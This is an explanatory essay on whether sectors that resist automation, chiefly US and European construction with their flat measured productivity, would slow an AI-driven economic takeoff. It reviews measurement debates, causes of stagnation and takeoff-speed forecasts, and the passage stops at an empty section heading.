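# Sectors that resist automation and what they imply for AI takeoff speed

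## What the argument about slow sectors claims

Productivity, the output an economy gets from the labour and materials it uses, has grown much faster in some industries than in others. Computing and construction lie near opposite ends of the range. In 1984 the capacity to do a billion arithmetic operations a second cost $46.4 million in 2018 dollars, according to HumanProgress' *Vastly Cheaper Computation*. By late 2017 it cost three cents, about 1.5 billion times less. Housing construction has had no comparable gain. *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter 2025) cites a US government study that counted 85 hours of labour for every 100 square feet of new housing in 1962. Modern estimates are about 86.5 hours, though a house today has more bathrooms and wastes less energy than a 1960s house.

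This contrast now matters to forecasts about artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect AI to speed up economic growth many times over, because it can help produce better AI, more chips and more robots. Others reply that an economy also needs buildings, power lines and hospitals, and that industries that hardly changed while computing became a billion times cheaper will hold back the rest.

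The sceptics' precedent is computing. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) estimated that computers had become at least 1.7 trillion times more powerful than a person calculating by hand. Yet US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and the arrival of computers made no lasting difference to that rate, as the economist Timothy Taylor points out on his blog, Conversable Economist (2026). *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than one from the 1970s, but its users are not 100 million times more productive, because a person must still decide which calculation is worth doing. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) concludes that firms need other investment and reorganisation before they can use computers well, and that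 this need, rather than computing power, holds productivity back.

### The terms

Labour productivity is real output (output adjusted for price changes) per worker or per hour worked. A crew that cuts the work needed to build a house from 2,000 hours to 1,000 has doubled its labour productivity. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with all measured inputs combined, including machines and materials as well as labour. If the crew saved those 1,000 hours by hiring a crane that costs as much as the wages saved, its labour productivity has doubled but its TFP has not changed.

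A task is one step of production that people or machines can do, such as threshing grain or laying bricks. Automation is the switch of a task from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write the condition for the switch as

ψ_k / r ≥ ψ_ℓ / w

where ψ_k is how much of the task one unit of machinery can do, r is the rent on that machinery, ψ_ℓ is how much one worker can do and w is the wage. In words, a firm automates when a dollar spent on machines gets at least as much of the task done as a dollar spent on wages. Take a machine that lays 300 bricks an hour and rents for $90, and a bricklayer who lays 100 an hour for $30. Both cost 30 cents a brick, so the firm is exactly on the edge of switching. At that edge the switch saves nothing, which means that automation does not raise productivity at the moment it happens. The gain comes afterwards, if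 the machine goes on improving faster than the bricklayer does.

Explosive growth is growth far above historical rates, and writers on AI often put the threshold at 30 percent a year for the world economy. At that rate, the economy doubles in about 2.6 years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent. In formal models, the term can have the stricter meaning of growth whose rate keeps rising.

A feedback loop is a cycle in which output raises the capacity to produce more of the same, as when robots build robots. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* examines a theory of long-run growth that attributes the acceleration of past centuries to such a loop. More output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke in the late 19th century, when people in richer countries stopped having more children as their incomes rose. Machines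 that can do human work would restore the loop, because output could again buy additional labour.

The feedback loops that concern AI forecasters have the same structure. Tom Davidson, a researcher who built one of the main models of AI takeoff, draws several of them in the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*. In one, better AI automates more tasks, the economic returns attract investment, and the investment pays for better AI. In another, AI speeds up chip research, which makes computing cheaper and lets developers train better AI. Jones and Tonetti describe a broader loop in which automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation.

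### Two meanings of takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly the world moves from AI with modest effects to AI with transformative ones. Forecasters measure it either by what AI systems can do or by what happens to the economy, and the two measures can give very different results.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a 2023 summary of lessons from his model, Davidson distinguishes "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff". Capabilities takeoff is the speed at which AI improves around the point of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Impact takeoff is the speed at which AI's effect on the world grows. His rough guess was that it would take about three years to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He guessed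 that firms and governments would take about ten years to go from using AI in 20 percent of economic tasks to using it in more than 95 percent, because new technologies usually spread slowly, workers and organisations facing replacement will try to block AI, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions.

Davidson held this view only weakly, and the order could reverse if AI companies keep their best systems for their own research and then release far more capable ones all at once. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes another way this could happen. AI could improve gradually but have little effect on the economy until it is close to transformative, and output would then jump suddenly.

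"Slow" is also relative. That post starts from a common definition, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, so someone who forecasts a slow takeoff in this sense expects far faster growth than someone who expects AI to add half a percentage point to growth.

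Others prefer to measure technological progress rather than output. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra asks how many years of progress at the old human pace would fit into each calendar year, in fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, once AI does all the scientists' thinking. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI soon but a transformed physical world much later. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it plausible that automated AI research would make AI far better very quickly, but says hardly anyone has worked out how long particular physical technologies would then take to build. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, physical production accelerates later and more slowly than AI capability.

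Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, adds goods together at their prices. Epoch AI notes that full automation would change those prices so much that measured growth could fall even while production grew explosively. Some forecasts therefore count physical output instead.

The argument about slow sectors concerns takeoff in output, however it is measured. Someone can accept it and still expect AI itself to improve very quickly, and Jones, for one, calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era.

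### Stagnant productivity and irreplaceable workers

A stagnant sector is an industry whose measured productivity barely grows. A resistant sector is one in which machines have replaced little of the human work, for whatever reason. Construction is the standard example of both, so the two are easy to confuse. Even if builders are no more productive than in 1962, it does not follow that machines cannot do a builder's job.

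A city with 1,000 bricklayers who each lay 500 bricks a day lays 500,000 in total, and it stays at that level unless it can find more bricklayers. Now suppose factories could make robots that also lay 500 bricks a day and never get faster. If they made enough to double the combined workforce every year, the city would have the equivalent of 32,000 bricklayers after five years. Together they would lay 16 million bricks a day, 32 times as many as before, although each worker or robot would still lay 500.

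Official statistics would give a confusing picture of this city. Labour productivity counts only human hours, so it would appear to rise 32-fold if the original 1,000 people stayed on. TFP counts the robots as an input, so it would show no improvement if a robot costs as much as a bricklayer. Neither measure would capture the city's new ability to manufacture its workforce, which is what matters for growth.

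Much of the case for a fast takeoff depends on the claim that robots can remove the labor limit on physical production. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that cheap tools have never removed this basic limit, because nobody could manufacture new workers to use them. Once factories can make robots that do the work, Binder reasons, production can expand by adding more robots, even if nobody invents anything new. The calculations in the second part of Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, assume that every industry keeps its current techniques and that robots and AI systems simply replace people.

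The opposite combination is also possible, with productivity rising while workers remain irreplaceable. A longer freight train carries more goods per crew member, but if the law requires two people on board, the railway cannot run more trains without hiring more people. The irreplaceable input can also be something other than labour, such as planning permission, without which a site cannot be built on however many robots are available.

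Decades of flat productivity in construction are only evidence that AI would leave the sector small or slow if whatever kept productivity flat would also stop robots from doing the work, or stop extra robots from increasing how much gets built.

### The four premises

The economist Eli Dourado made an early version of the argument in *Heretical thoughts on AI* (January 2023). The essay went through four large parts of the US economy and found that the main obstacle in each was something computers had not touched: land-use policy in housing, permits and lawsuits in energy, rules and politics in transport, and the cost of clinical trials in health. Dourado worried that AI might change everything "except the economy". Jones and Tonetti give the idea its modern economic form, with a model in which slow tasks limit what fast ones can achieve.

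1. Some sectors have resisted automation for decades while the technology around them improved.
2. Those sectors will go on resisting it when AI is far more capable than today.
3. The rest of the economy cannot do without what they produce.
4. The feedback loops by which AI could speed up growth run through them.

Therefore takeoff, measured in economic output, will be slow.

The first premise is a claim about history. It would be refuted if better measurement showed that machines had taken over much of the work in these sectors and that the statistics had missed the gains. The premise supports the forecast in premise 2, but the forecast could be true without it, because a sector that has automated well in the past might still stall at the last few tasks that need manual work or a person's signature.

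The two camps differ most openly on whether the resistance will continue. Premise 2 would be false if AI-run machines legally did the ordinary work of these sectors at a competitive price. Binder expects this to happen, arguing that a system able to do every remote job, from engineering to animation, would also have the skills to operate a robot. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder adds that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen. Binder allows that this forecast may be right, but considers it a claim about technology rather than economics.

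Premise 3 depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily more of one thing makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential, and a slow one becomes a weak link that limits total output however much the others improve. The premise would fail if firms and households could easily switch to other goods and methods as the output of the slow sectors grew scarce.

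The claim about feedback loops applies only to sectors that the loop depends on. People may always want human babysitters and singers, and may spend a growing share of their income on them, while factories go on making robots that make factories. Those sectors resist AI and people will not give them up, but the loop that multiplies machines does not depend on them. Binder makes the same point about doctors and lawyers. Construction is a harder case, because someone has to build the chip plants and power stations. Premise 4 would fail if there were a way to expand the production of AI, chips, robots and research that needed little from any sector still dependent on people.

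The conclusion also varies in strength. A weak link may cap output permanently, or it may hold growth back only until someone automates it. Jones expects weak links to delay the large gains, but still thinks it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate. Binder grants that the slow spread of AGI through the economy could delay an industrial explosion, but thinks a few years of delay matter little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously weak links constrain growth.

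## How flat construction productivity is, and how it is measured

The best-known evidence for the first premise comes from US construction. In *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2022) used the government's national accounts to compare construction productivity with that of the whole economy from 1950 to 2020. Their main measure is real value added per worker. Value added is an industry's revenue minus what it pays other firms for materials and services, so it counts only what builders contribute.

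Value added per worker grew faster in construction than in the economy as a whole through the 1950s and well into the 1960s. By 1970 it had begun to fall in construction, and it fell by about 1 percent a year for the next half century. A construction worker in 2020 produced about 40 percent less than one in 1970, and also less than one in 1950. Between 1950 and 2020, output per worker roughly tripled in the whole economy and rose more than ninefold in manufacturing. Total factor productivity in construction was also lower in 2020 than in 1950.

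Other summaries give the fall since 1970 as "more than 30 percent", a figure that appears in the Richmond Fed's *Five Decades of Decline*. Like the previous figure, it measures the change in real output per worker from 1970 to 2020, but neither publication explains why the two differ. The gap probably comes from revisions to past data, since the Richmond Fed used a later edition of the national accounts. The trade news site Lesprom reports a Goldman Sachs estimate of a 30 percent fall between 1970 and 2024.

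A miscount of workers probably did not cause the decline. Goolsbee and Syverson checked three official counts of construction employment, which move almost exactly together and show no jump in the late 1960s. Surveys miss some subcontractors and undocumented workers, but the Richmond Fed points out that including them would make the decline larger, because the same output would be divided among more people. Builders also kept investing. Their stock of buildings and equipment grew 7.8-fold between 1950 and 2020, compared with 6.5-fold for the whole economy. Most of the doubt is therefore about the output figures.

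### What a price deflator does

Houses, roads and power stations can't be added up directly, so statisticians add up the money spent on them and divide by a price deflator, an index of how much the price of the same building has risen since a base year. The result is real output, which should change only if builders produce more buildings or better ones.

Suppose ten workers build ten houses in a year and sell them for $100,000 each, for a total of $1 million. Decades later, ten workers build nine houses in a year and sell them for $300,000 each, for a total of $2.7 million. An exact copy of the old house would now sell for $200,000, and buyers pay the other $100,000 for better insulation, wiring and kitchens. The correct deflator is 2, because the price of the same house has doubled. Real output is therefore $1.35 million, and productivity has risen by 35 percent.

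Suppose the statisticians do not notice that the houses are better. They treat the whole price rise from $100,000 to $300,000 as inflation and use a deflator of 3. Real output is then measured at $900,000, and productivity seems to have fallen by 10 percent.

The choice of deflator matters just as much in the real data. Measured in current dollars, construction has kept a fairly steady share of US GDP, about 4.3 percent on average. From 1950 to 1969, the construction deflator and the general price index both rose by about 2.4 percent a year. After 1970, the general index rose by 3.37 percent a year and the construction deflator by 5.47 percent. Over fifty years, a gap of that size makes construction about 2.7 times as expensive relative to the general price level. When Goolsbee and Syverson replaced the construction deflator with the general one, construction productivity grew almost as fast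 as productivity in the whole economy instead of declining.

However, the general index is the wrong one for measuring construction output. Dividing builders' revenue by it gives the amount of other goods that revenue could buy, which can rise while builders produce fewer buildings. The substitution shows only that the decline depends on the construction deflator, and therefore on whether buildings of the same quality really became that much more expensive.

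Goolsbee and Syverson looked for ordinary reasons why construction prices might have risen faster than prices in general. Prices of builders' materials rose about as fast as prices in general, pay in construction rose only 0.14 percentage points a year faster than elsewhere, and profit margins barely moved. So either builders came to need more labour, materials and equipment for each building, or the deflator became less accurate. An error that had always been present in the deflator would have held down measured growth in the 1950s too, so it could not explain why the trend reversed around 1970, though it could still make slow growth look like decline.

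### How much quality goes uncounted

*Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction* (Garcia and Molloy, 2025), by two Federal Reserve economists, tries to estimate how large the error might be. It starts with the Census Bureau's price index for new single-family houses. The Bureau records features including floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms, a garage, the wall material and the type of heating, and estimates how much each adds to a house's price. It then calculates what a house with a fixed set of these features would cost in each period. The index therefore does not count the added price of a bigger house as inflation, but it does count the added price of better windows or a granite countertop, because the Bureau does not record them.

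Errors in this index affect more than housing, because statisticians also use it in the deflators for other types of construction. For years before 1997, it makes up half of the deflator for nonresidential buildings. Garcia and Molloy calculate that an error in the index would affect nearly half of all measured construction output.

One of several tests for quality improvements that the Census index might have missed compared the costs of building eight houses in 1987 and in 2019. The houses were specified in detail, down to the countertop, and the costs came from RSMeans, a guide that contractors use to prepare estimates. They rose by an average of 3.2 percent a year, the same rate as the Census index, which suggests that the index has little or no bias.

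Differences in quality ratings could cause a larger error. Houses that tax assessors rate highly sell for about 18 percent more than other houses with the same recorded features. Garcia and Molloy calculated that even if no new house deserved a high rating in 1987 and every new house did in 2019, a deliberately extreme assumption, the index would have overstated inflation by only about 0.5 percentage points a year. Energy efficiency, perhaps the most obvious improvement, accounts for less. Houses built in the 2000s and 2010s use about a quarter less energy than those built in the 1970s and 1980s, but the saving adds only about 0.2 percent a year to the value of the structure.

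The largest estimate is that the index overstates inflation by 0.8 percentage points a year. Garcia and Molloy reached this statistical bound by assuming that unrecorded features have contributed as much to rising prices as recorded ones, such as size and bathrooms. They consider this generous because the recorded features improved a great deal. For example, the share of new houses with at least three bathrooms tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s.

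For construction as a whole, this worst case comes to about 0.6 percentage points a year once smaller errors are added. Correcting for it changes the trend between 1987 and 2019 from a slow decline to no growth. All other major industries averaged growth of at least 1 percent a year over the same period. Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, makes a correction of similar size for 1990 to 2024, which reduces the decline from 1.0 percent a year to 0.3 percent.

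Potter describes a different fault in some deflators. One widely used index tracks the price of 200 hours of labour, 25 tons of steel and fixed amounts of cement and lumber. If builders learn to put up the same wall in half the time, the index does not fall, because an hour of labour costs what it did before. The productivity figures therefore do not reflect the improvement. Garcia and Molloy estimate that this fault now lowers measured growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year, since input prices serve as deflators for only part of the sector. Potter also cites the researcher Paul Teicholz, who tried seven deflators and found that construction productivity fell slightly between 1964 and 2012, while productivity in the rest of the economy rose 2.5 times.

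### Counting houses instead of dollars

Counting buildings is another way to measure productivity without relying on a deflator. Goolsbee and Syverson divided the number of homes completed each year by the number of homebuilding employees. Single-family houses completed per employee fell from 2.63 a year in the early 1990s to 2.35 in the late 2010s. For apartments, the figure fell from 10.6 to 10.0. An older series, covering all homebuilding from 1972 to 2002, fell from 3.1 homes per worker to 2.1.

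The older series probably exaggerates the decline, because it includes workers who repair and remodel existing homes but counts only new homes as output. Potter reports that renovation's share of residential construction spending has roughly doubled since 1970, to nearly half. If workers moved from building to renovating, the number of new homes per worker would fall even if every crew worked as fast as before.

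Counting houses avoids errors in prices but misses changes in quality. In the example above, the number of houses per worker falls from 1 to 0.9, the same false 10 percent decline that the faulty deflator produced. Size, at least, is easy to correct for. The average new single-family house grew from 1,660 square feet in 1973 to 2,480 in 2020. When Goolsbee and Syverson counted floor area instead of houses, output per worker in single-family building rose by about 0.5 percent a year from 1990 to 2020, a quarter of the growth rate in the whole economy. They found no clear trend for apartments.

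The hours of work needed to build a given area of housing have also changed little. The government study that Potter cites found 82 hours per 100 square feet in 1969, slightly fewer than in 1962 or today. The modern number comes from estimating guides, so a difference of a few hours means little, but a large saving of labour would still be visible.

Evidence on individual tasks is more mixed. A 2002 study by Goodrum, Haas and Glover used estimating guides to compare 200 construction tasks in 1976 and 1998. Labour productivity rose by an average of 31 percent, or about 1.2 percent a year. Potter compared 40 tasks using guides from 1954, 1985 and 2003, and found that workers were, on average, installing materials no faster. The cost of the tasks had risen about as fast as consumer prices.

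Even if Goodrum and colleagues are right that individual tasks have become faster, buildings may not go up faster, because each one now requires more tasks. A crew framing an outside wall today also has to fit metal ties and anchors to resist hurricanes and earthquakes. Few houses had these in the 1960s. Safety rules can add work too. Hours per wall would then stay flat even as hours per nail fell. Some of the missing productivity growth may therefore have gone into making buildings stronger and safer.

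### Materials and location

Goolsbee and Syverson also divided builders' real output by the real quantity of materials and services they buy from other firms. In construction this ratio rose until the late 1960s and then fell for fifty years, while across all industries it rose slowly. Spending on these purchases also fell from 60.5 percent of builders' revenue in the early 1950s to 48.9 percent in the late 2010s, as labour and capital took larger shares. They conclude that builders got worse at turning materials into buildings and came to rely more on their own workers and equipment.

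This evidence isn't fully independent, because real output in the ratio depends on a construction deflator. An overstated deflator would produce a false decline here too, with a similar turning point. The purchases also include subcontractors' work. If builders did more of that work themselves, purchases would fall as a share of revenue without any change in how efficiently anyone used lumber.

In many industries, average productivity rises partly because more productive businesses take market share from less productive ones. Goolsbee and Syverson looked for this shift among US states between 1972 and 2017. They found that states with more output per construction worker tended to lose share of national construction over five-year periods. Over the full 45 years, they found no clear relationship between a state's productivity and its change in share. Chicago Booth's *US Construction Has a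 Productivity Problem* lists Alaska, Michigan and California among the states that started with high productivity, and New Mexico, Virginia and Arkansas among those that started low.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this result, because a productive builder in Michigan, unlike a productive car plant, cannot supply buyers in Arizona. The test also measures output per worker in dollars, so a state may look productive because building there is expensive. Garcia and Molloy avoided that problem by measuring the floor area of new single-family houses per construction worker in each state from 1980 to 2019. Even after they added 0.8 percentage points to every state's annual growth to account for unmeasured quality improvements, growth was near or below zero in about 80 percent of states.

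### Other countries

Construction productivity has also been weak outside the United States. Goolsbee and Syverson looked at 29 countries from 1996 to 2019, using data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Construction productivity fell in 16 of them, but across all 29 it still grew by an average of 0.4 percent a year, compared with 1.6 percent for their economies as a whole.

European figures since then are mostly worse. The Dutch bank ING (2025) found that productivity had fallen in both the EU and the US since the start of the 2000s, though less in the EU, where it fell 15 percent according to Construction Briefing's report on ING's figures, *Why is the EU construction sector steadily outperforming the US?* According to the European Commission, productivity has fallen further in construction since 2019 than in any other industrial sector. A study by the research institute DIW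 Berlin, reported in trend's *Deutsche Baubranche hat Produktivitätsproblem* (2026), found that construction productivity in Germany was almost 30 percent lower in 2025 than in 2010, with declines in every branch of construction and every size of firm.

The table converts these totals into average yearly changes.

| Place | Period | Change in construction labour productivity per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
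| United States | 1970–2020 | −1.0% | Goolsbee and Syverson |
| European Union | since 2000 | about −0.7% | Construction Briefing |
| Germany | 2010–2025 | about −2.3% | trend |
| Austria | 2005–2023 | −3.1% | SOLID |
| 29 OECD countries, average | 1996–2019 | +0.4% | Goolsbee and Syverson |

Peng's 2026 analysis for Goldman Sachs ranks the United States last among advanced economies in construction productivity growth. Germany and Austria have had steeper falls over shorter, more recent periods, so the ranking depends on the years chosen. It also depends on each country's deflator.

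The Austrian figure is a good reason for caution. A fall of 3.1 percent a year from 2005 to 2023 adds up to more than 40 percent. KHL's *Report aligns rising EU construction prices with falling productivity*, which draws on earlier ING research, puts the Austrian decline since 1995 at more than 15 percent. The two figures are compatible only if productivity rose strongly before 2005 or the earlier estimate greatly understated the decline. SOLID's *Produktivität in der Bauwirtschaft*, which reports the larger figure, questions what it measures and notes that documentation, safety rules and quality requirements also take up staff time.

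### How much of the decline is real

The strongest evidence of progress comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose researchers used a deflator specific to each type of building. The trade magazine ENR reports that, by this measure, labour productivity in apartment building rose by 3.7 percent a year from 1987 to 2016, which would be good for any industry. In single-family building it rose by only 1.1 percent a year.

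It conflicts with Goolsbee and Syverson's count, in which the number of apartments per worker did not rise. Better apartments could explain part of the difference. Garcia and Molloy cite a study of two standard apartment buildings whose construction cost rose by less than 2 percent a year between 2012 and 2020, while the official price index for apartments rose by 5 percent. If the index recorded improvements in quality as inflation, productivity growth in apartment construction was higher than the official statistics imply. But Garcia and Molloy warn that the study may have missed rising management and design costs.

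Apartments may therefore be a real exception within a stagnant sector. For US construction as a whole, the corrected estimates of productivity since the late 1980s range from a slight decline to no change.

The figures for the years before 1987 are less certain, because Garcia and Molloy's tests do not cover those years. If their worst-case error of 0.6 points a year had applied since 1970, the 40 percent fall would shrink to about 20 percent, and an average error of 1 point a year would eliminate it. The error may have been larger in the 1970s, when the deflators for nonresidential buildings were cruder. Steven Allen argued in 1985 that poor deflators, together with a shift towards single-family houses, which take more labour, could explain the weak figures for 1968 to 1978.

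Measurement error would have to be far larger than estimated to account for the stagnation. Output per worker in the US economy doubled between 1970 and 2020. For construction to have kept pace, its deflator would have to have overstated inflation by about 2.4 percentage points a year for fifty years, four times Garcia and Molloy's worst-case estimate.

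## Why construction has not followed manufacturing

For about 35 years, American homebuilding kept pace with manufacturing. *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) traces the number of new homes per construction worker back to 1900. It barely changed until the mid-1930s, rose steeply until about 1970, often faster than cars per worker in the car industry, and then fell. In 2022, general contractors started 0.98 homes per employee, almost the same as in 1939 (0.96). Over roughly the same period, cars per worker rose from about 5 a year to 25, and manufacturing output per worker rose tenfold.

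Lasting features of the work can explain why building is hard to improve, but they don't by themselves explain why productivity stagnated around 1970. Houses were bulky and building sites uneven in 1950 too, when productivity was rising quickly. Either something else changed around 1970, or the earlier gains came from improvements that builders could make only once.

### What factories have that building sites lack

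Manufacturing gets cheaper through several connected processes. Workers who repeat a step get faster at it, and engineers can design a machine to take it over. High volume spreads the cost of the machine over many products, and steady orders keep it busy. An indoor site keeps out the weather and lets the manufacturer put every tool in the best place. Inputs such as steel also get cheaper as suppliers make the same kinds of improvement. Before the Bessemer process, according to Potter, the charcoal alone for a ton of steel took about 1,000 days of labour.

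A machine is easier to justify when its cost is spread over more units. Suppose a machine costs $7 million and lasts ten years. In a plant that makes 200,000 cars a year, it adds $3.50 to the cost of each car and pays for itself if it saves a few minutes of work per car. In a plant that makes 700 houses a year, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each house. Seven hundred a year is close to the average for US factories that make manufactured homes, once known as mobile homes or trailers. De Valence (2021) counted 136 such factories, which made nearly 95,000 homes in 2021.

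Even the whole market is small by industrial standards. US builders put up about 1 million single-family homes a year, while Americans buy about 15 million cars, 100 million smartphones and 100 billion aluminium cans. Most other types of building sell in far smaller numbers than houses.

Construction also has less to gain from cheaper materials. Materials make up about half the cost of building a house, and lumber, drywall and concrete already come from large, efficient factories. Potter considers them about as cheap by weight or volume as anything people make. This limits how far the cost of a house can fall, but it cannot explain flat labour productivity, because builders could still save on labour, which is the other half of the cost.

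### Varying sites and bulky products

Building sites differ in slope, soil, shape and the position of water and power connections. Requirements for wind, earthquakes and temperature vary by region, and about 20,000 US authorities issue building permits under their own rules. McKinsey's *Delivering on construction productivity is no longer optional* adds that companies tend to design each project from scratch, which hinders the use of standard parts.

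The best evidence that variation matters comes from Levitt & Sons, which eliminated most of it when building houses on Long Island. The firm bought 1,400 acres of farmland in 1947, split construction into 26 steps, and moved a separate team for each step along rows of nearly identical houses. By 1948 it was finishing more than 35 houses a day, and it eventually built just over 17,000 there.

Levitt's success also suggests that variation can be overcome. Buyers still seem to accept uniform houses. D'Amico and colleagues found that houses in large developments sell at a discount of less than 2 percent compared with similar houses elsewhere, and Potter has found little evidence that a taste for unique homes prevents mass production. A builder with enough land and permission could still work as Levitt did, but few now have both.

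Bulk is harder to avoid, because a factory that makes whole houses has to divide them into pieces that fit on a truck, strengthen the pieces to survive the journey and join them again on site. Conventional builders have none of these costs. Potter says a factory can usually serve only customers within about a day's drive, and the technology writer Austin Vernon puts the limit at a few hundred miles. The country therefore has many small house factories instead of a few huge ones, and the work inside them is much like the work on a building site.

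These costs do not always rule out factory production. Vernon estimates that manufactured homes cost $50 to $60 per square foot, compared with a little over $100 for new construction overall, though part of the saving comes from cheaper finishes. Smaller parts, such as roof trusses and windows, are also easy to transport. According to Pro Builder's *Study*, research by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, found that on-site builders have come to rely more on prefabricated components, with some cost savings. Bulk is therefore a good explanation for why factories rarely build whole houses, but a weaker one for why productivity stopped growing.

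### Small firms, thin margins and risk

Two-fifths of the people who build new single-family houses work in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2 percent of manufacturing workers. A small builder has few projects over which to spread the cost of a new machine or method.

Most projects also involve many subcontractors. They work from drawings that leave parts of the building undefined, and they fill the gaps from experience. Potter argues that this makes new methods expensive, because someone has to produce fuller drawings and retrain the workers, and a mistake can push the project far over budget.

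Competitive bidding also discourages investment. McKinsey reports a common complaint that the winning bidder is the firm that most underestimated the risks, and cites a study in which 44 percent of 2,700 projects lost money. Construction companies have historically spent less than 1 percent of revenue on information technology, under a third of the share common in car making and aerospace. Managers also have little reason to test a better method for the benefit of later projects, because they must meet the current project's budget and deadline.

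Large builders appear to be more productive. D'Amico and colleagues found that US homebuilders with at least 500 employees produce four times as many homes per employee as those with fewer than 20. However, productive builders tend to grow, so productivity may partly explain their size. The count also leaves out subcontractors' workers, which overstates large firms' advantage if they subcontract more. Across all types of construction, the researchers found a much weaker relationship after subtracting payments to subcontractors, implying that a firm with ten times as many employees earns about 26 percent more revenue per employee.

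Legal and financial liability makes the industry more cautious. Architects and engineers usually will not specify a new building system until a major laboratory has tested it. Under a lump-sum contract, the builder often pays for unexpected problems. In 2020, a large Dutch company stopped bidding for the biggest projects after it had to cover cost overruns on government infrastructure.

It is hard to say how much this caution lowers productivity, because the evidence consists mostly of examples. Builders have also adopted many new products, including drywall, power tools, wood trusses and prefabricated windows. Risk probably deters them most from methods that require several trades to change at once, which could include the methods that would raise productivity the most.

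### Slumps in demand

In a recession, a conventional builder can cut costs by hiring fewer subcontractors, but a factory owner still has to pay for the factory. If a plant has fixed costs of $10 million a year and makes 500 homes, those costs add $20,000 to each home. If orders halve, they add $40,000. For this reason, Vernon observes, prefabrication companies tend to fail when the housing market declines.

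Booms can reduce productivity too, because firms hire inexperienced workers. McKinsey cites industrial piping projects on the US Gulf Coast, where productivity fell by 40 percent or more each time the labour market tightened.

Car makers also go through deep slumps, yet they still invest heavily in machinery. One difference is that they can sell a car anywhere in the country or abroad, while a house factory depends on demand within a day's drive. Unstable demand therefore probably does the most damage when transport costs are high. Unstable demand is a poor explanation for the change around 1970, since homebuilding had booms and slumps before then.

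### Building codes and land-use rules

Many US building codes prescribe particular materials and methods instead of setting a standard that the finished building must meet, so a cheaper method may be illegal even if it works as well. Most US apartment buildings need two staircases, while many European ones need only one. Plumbers' unions have lobbied against plastic pipes, which are easier for people who aren't plumbers to install. Organisations that write model codes update them only every three to five years, and some states still use codes from 2012 or 2015. Tall timber buildings took more than a decade to gain approval.

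A code that requires a second staircase causes a one-time increase in building costs. To hold productivity down for fifty years, codes would have to keep getting stricter or keep blocking new methods. International comparisons are also evidence against codes as the main cause. *Offsite Construction*, a 2024 article by Rekhi and Reardon for the US housing department, describes a shift towards performance-based codes in Sweden, Japan and the United Kingdom, yet construction productivity has been weak across most rich countries.

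Land-use rules govern what can be built on a site and who has to agree. D'Amico and colleagues developed a model of how such rules could reduce productivity without banning any technology. In it, the chance that officials approve a project falls as the project gets larger:

a(b) = (b₀ / b)^ρ

Here b is the number of homes proposed, b₀ is the largest number that officials are certain to approve, and ρ measures how strict they are, from 0 to 1. Suppose b₀ is 1 and ρ is 0.5. A proposal for 4 homes then has a 50 percent chance of approval, and a proposal for 100 homes has a 10 percent chance. The smaller proposal yields 2 homes on average and the larger one yields 10, so proposing 25 times as many homes yields only five times as many.

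Developers in the model respond by proposing smaller projects. Their firms then stay small too, because a manager can supervise two projects of 100 houses more easily than 100 projects of two. Small firms gain less from better technology, so they invest less in it. Rules that make it expensive to enter an industry instead reduce the number of firms, which leaves the remaining firms larger and with more reason to invest. This could explain why manufacturing kept improving while regulation of both industries increased.

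Lawsuits over land use became more common after about 1973, roughly when homebuilding and car making diverged, which is consistent with land-use regulation having held back construction. The share of new single-family homes supplied by the largest 1 percent of housing projects fell from 37 percent in 1950–51 to 24 percent in 2018–19. Levitt's development in Pennsylvania covered 6,000 acres, while the largest plot in a sample of 3,640 purchases between 2013 and 2018 covered 1,049 acres.

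The paper's best-known result is that US homebuilders would be about 60 percent more productive if they were as large as manufacturers. D'Amico and colleagues calculated this by hypothetically moving workers from small firms to large ones and assuming that size causes half of the productivity difference between them. The gain would be 119 percent if size caused all of the difference, and 12 percent if it caused only a tenth. The calculation does not show that looser rules would produce firms of that size.

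Other results in the paper suggest a smaller role for regulation. The median housing project contained a single home throughout 1950 to 2019, including the years of rapid growth. Atlanta has plenty of land and looser rules than San Francisco, but its projects are about as small as those in the rest of the sample. Regulation stricter by about the gap between those two cities is associated with only about 5 percent less revenue per construction employee. The paper also has no data following places before and after their rules changed, which would better test cause and effect.

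Peng's comparison of countries for Goldman Sachs implies a larger effect. It estimates that tighter regulation since the 1960s has reduced US construction productivity growth by 0.7 percentage points a year, with approval delays having the largest effect. Over 55 years, that would leave a worker about a third less productive than otherwise. The estimate is uncertain because countries differ in many other ways, but of the proposed causes, land-use regulation best fits the timing of the decline.

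### Little innovation

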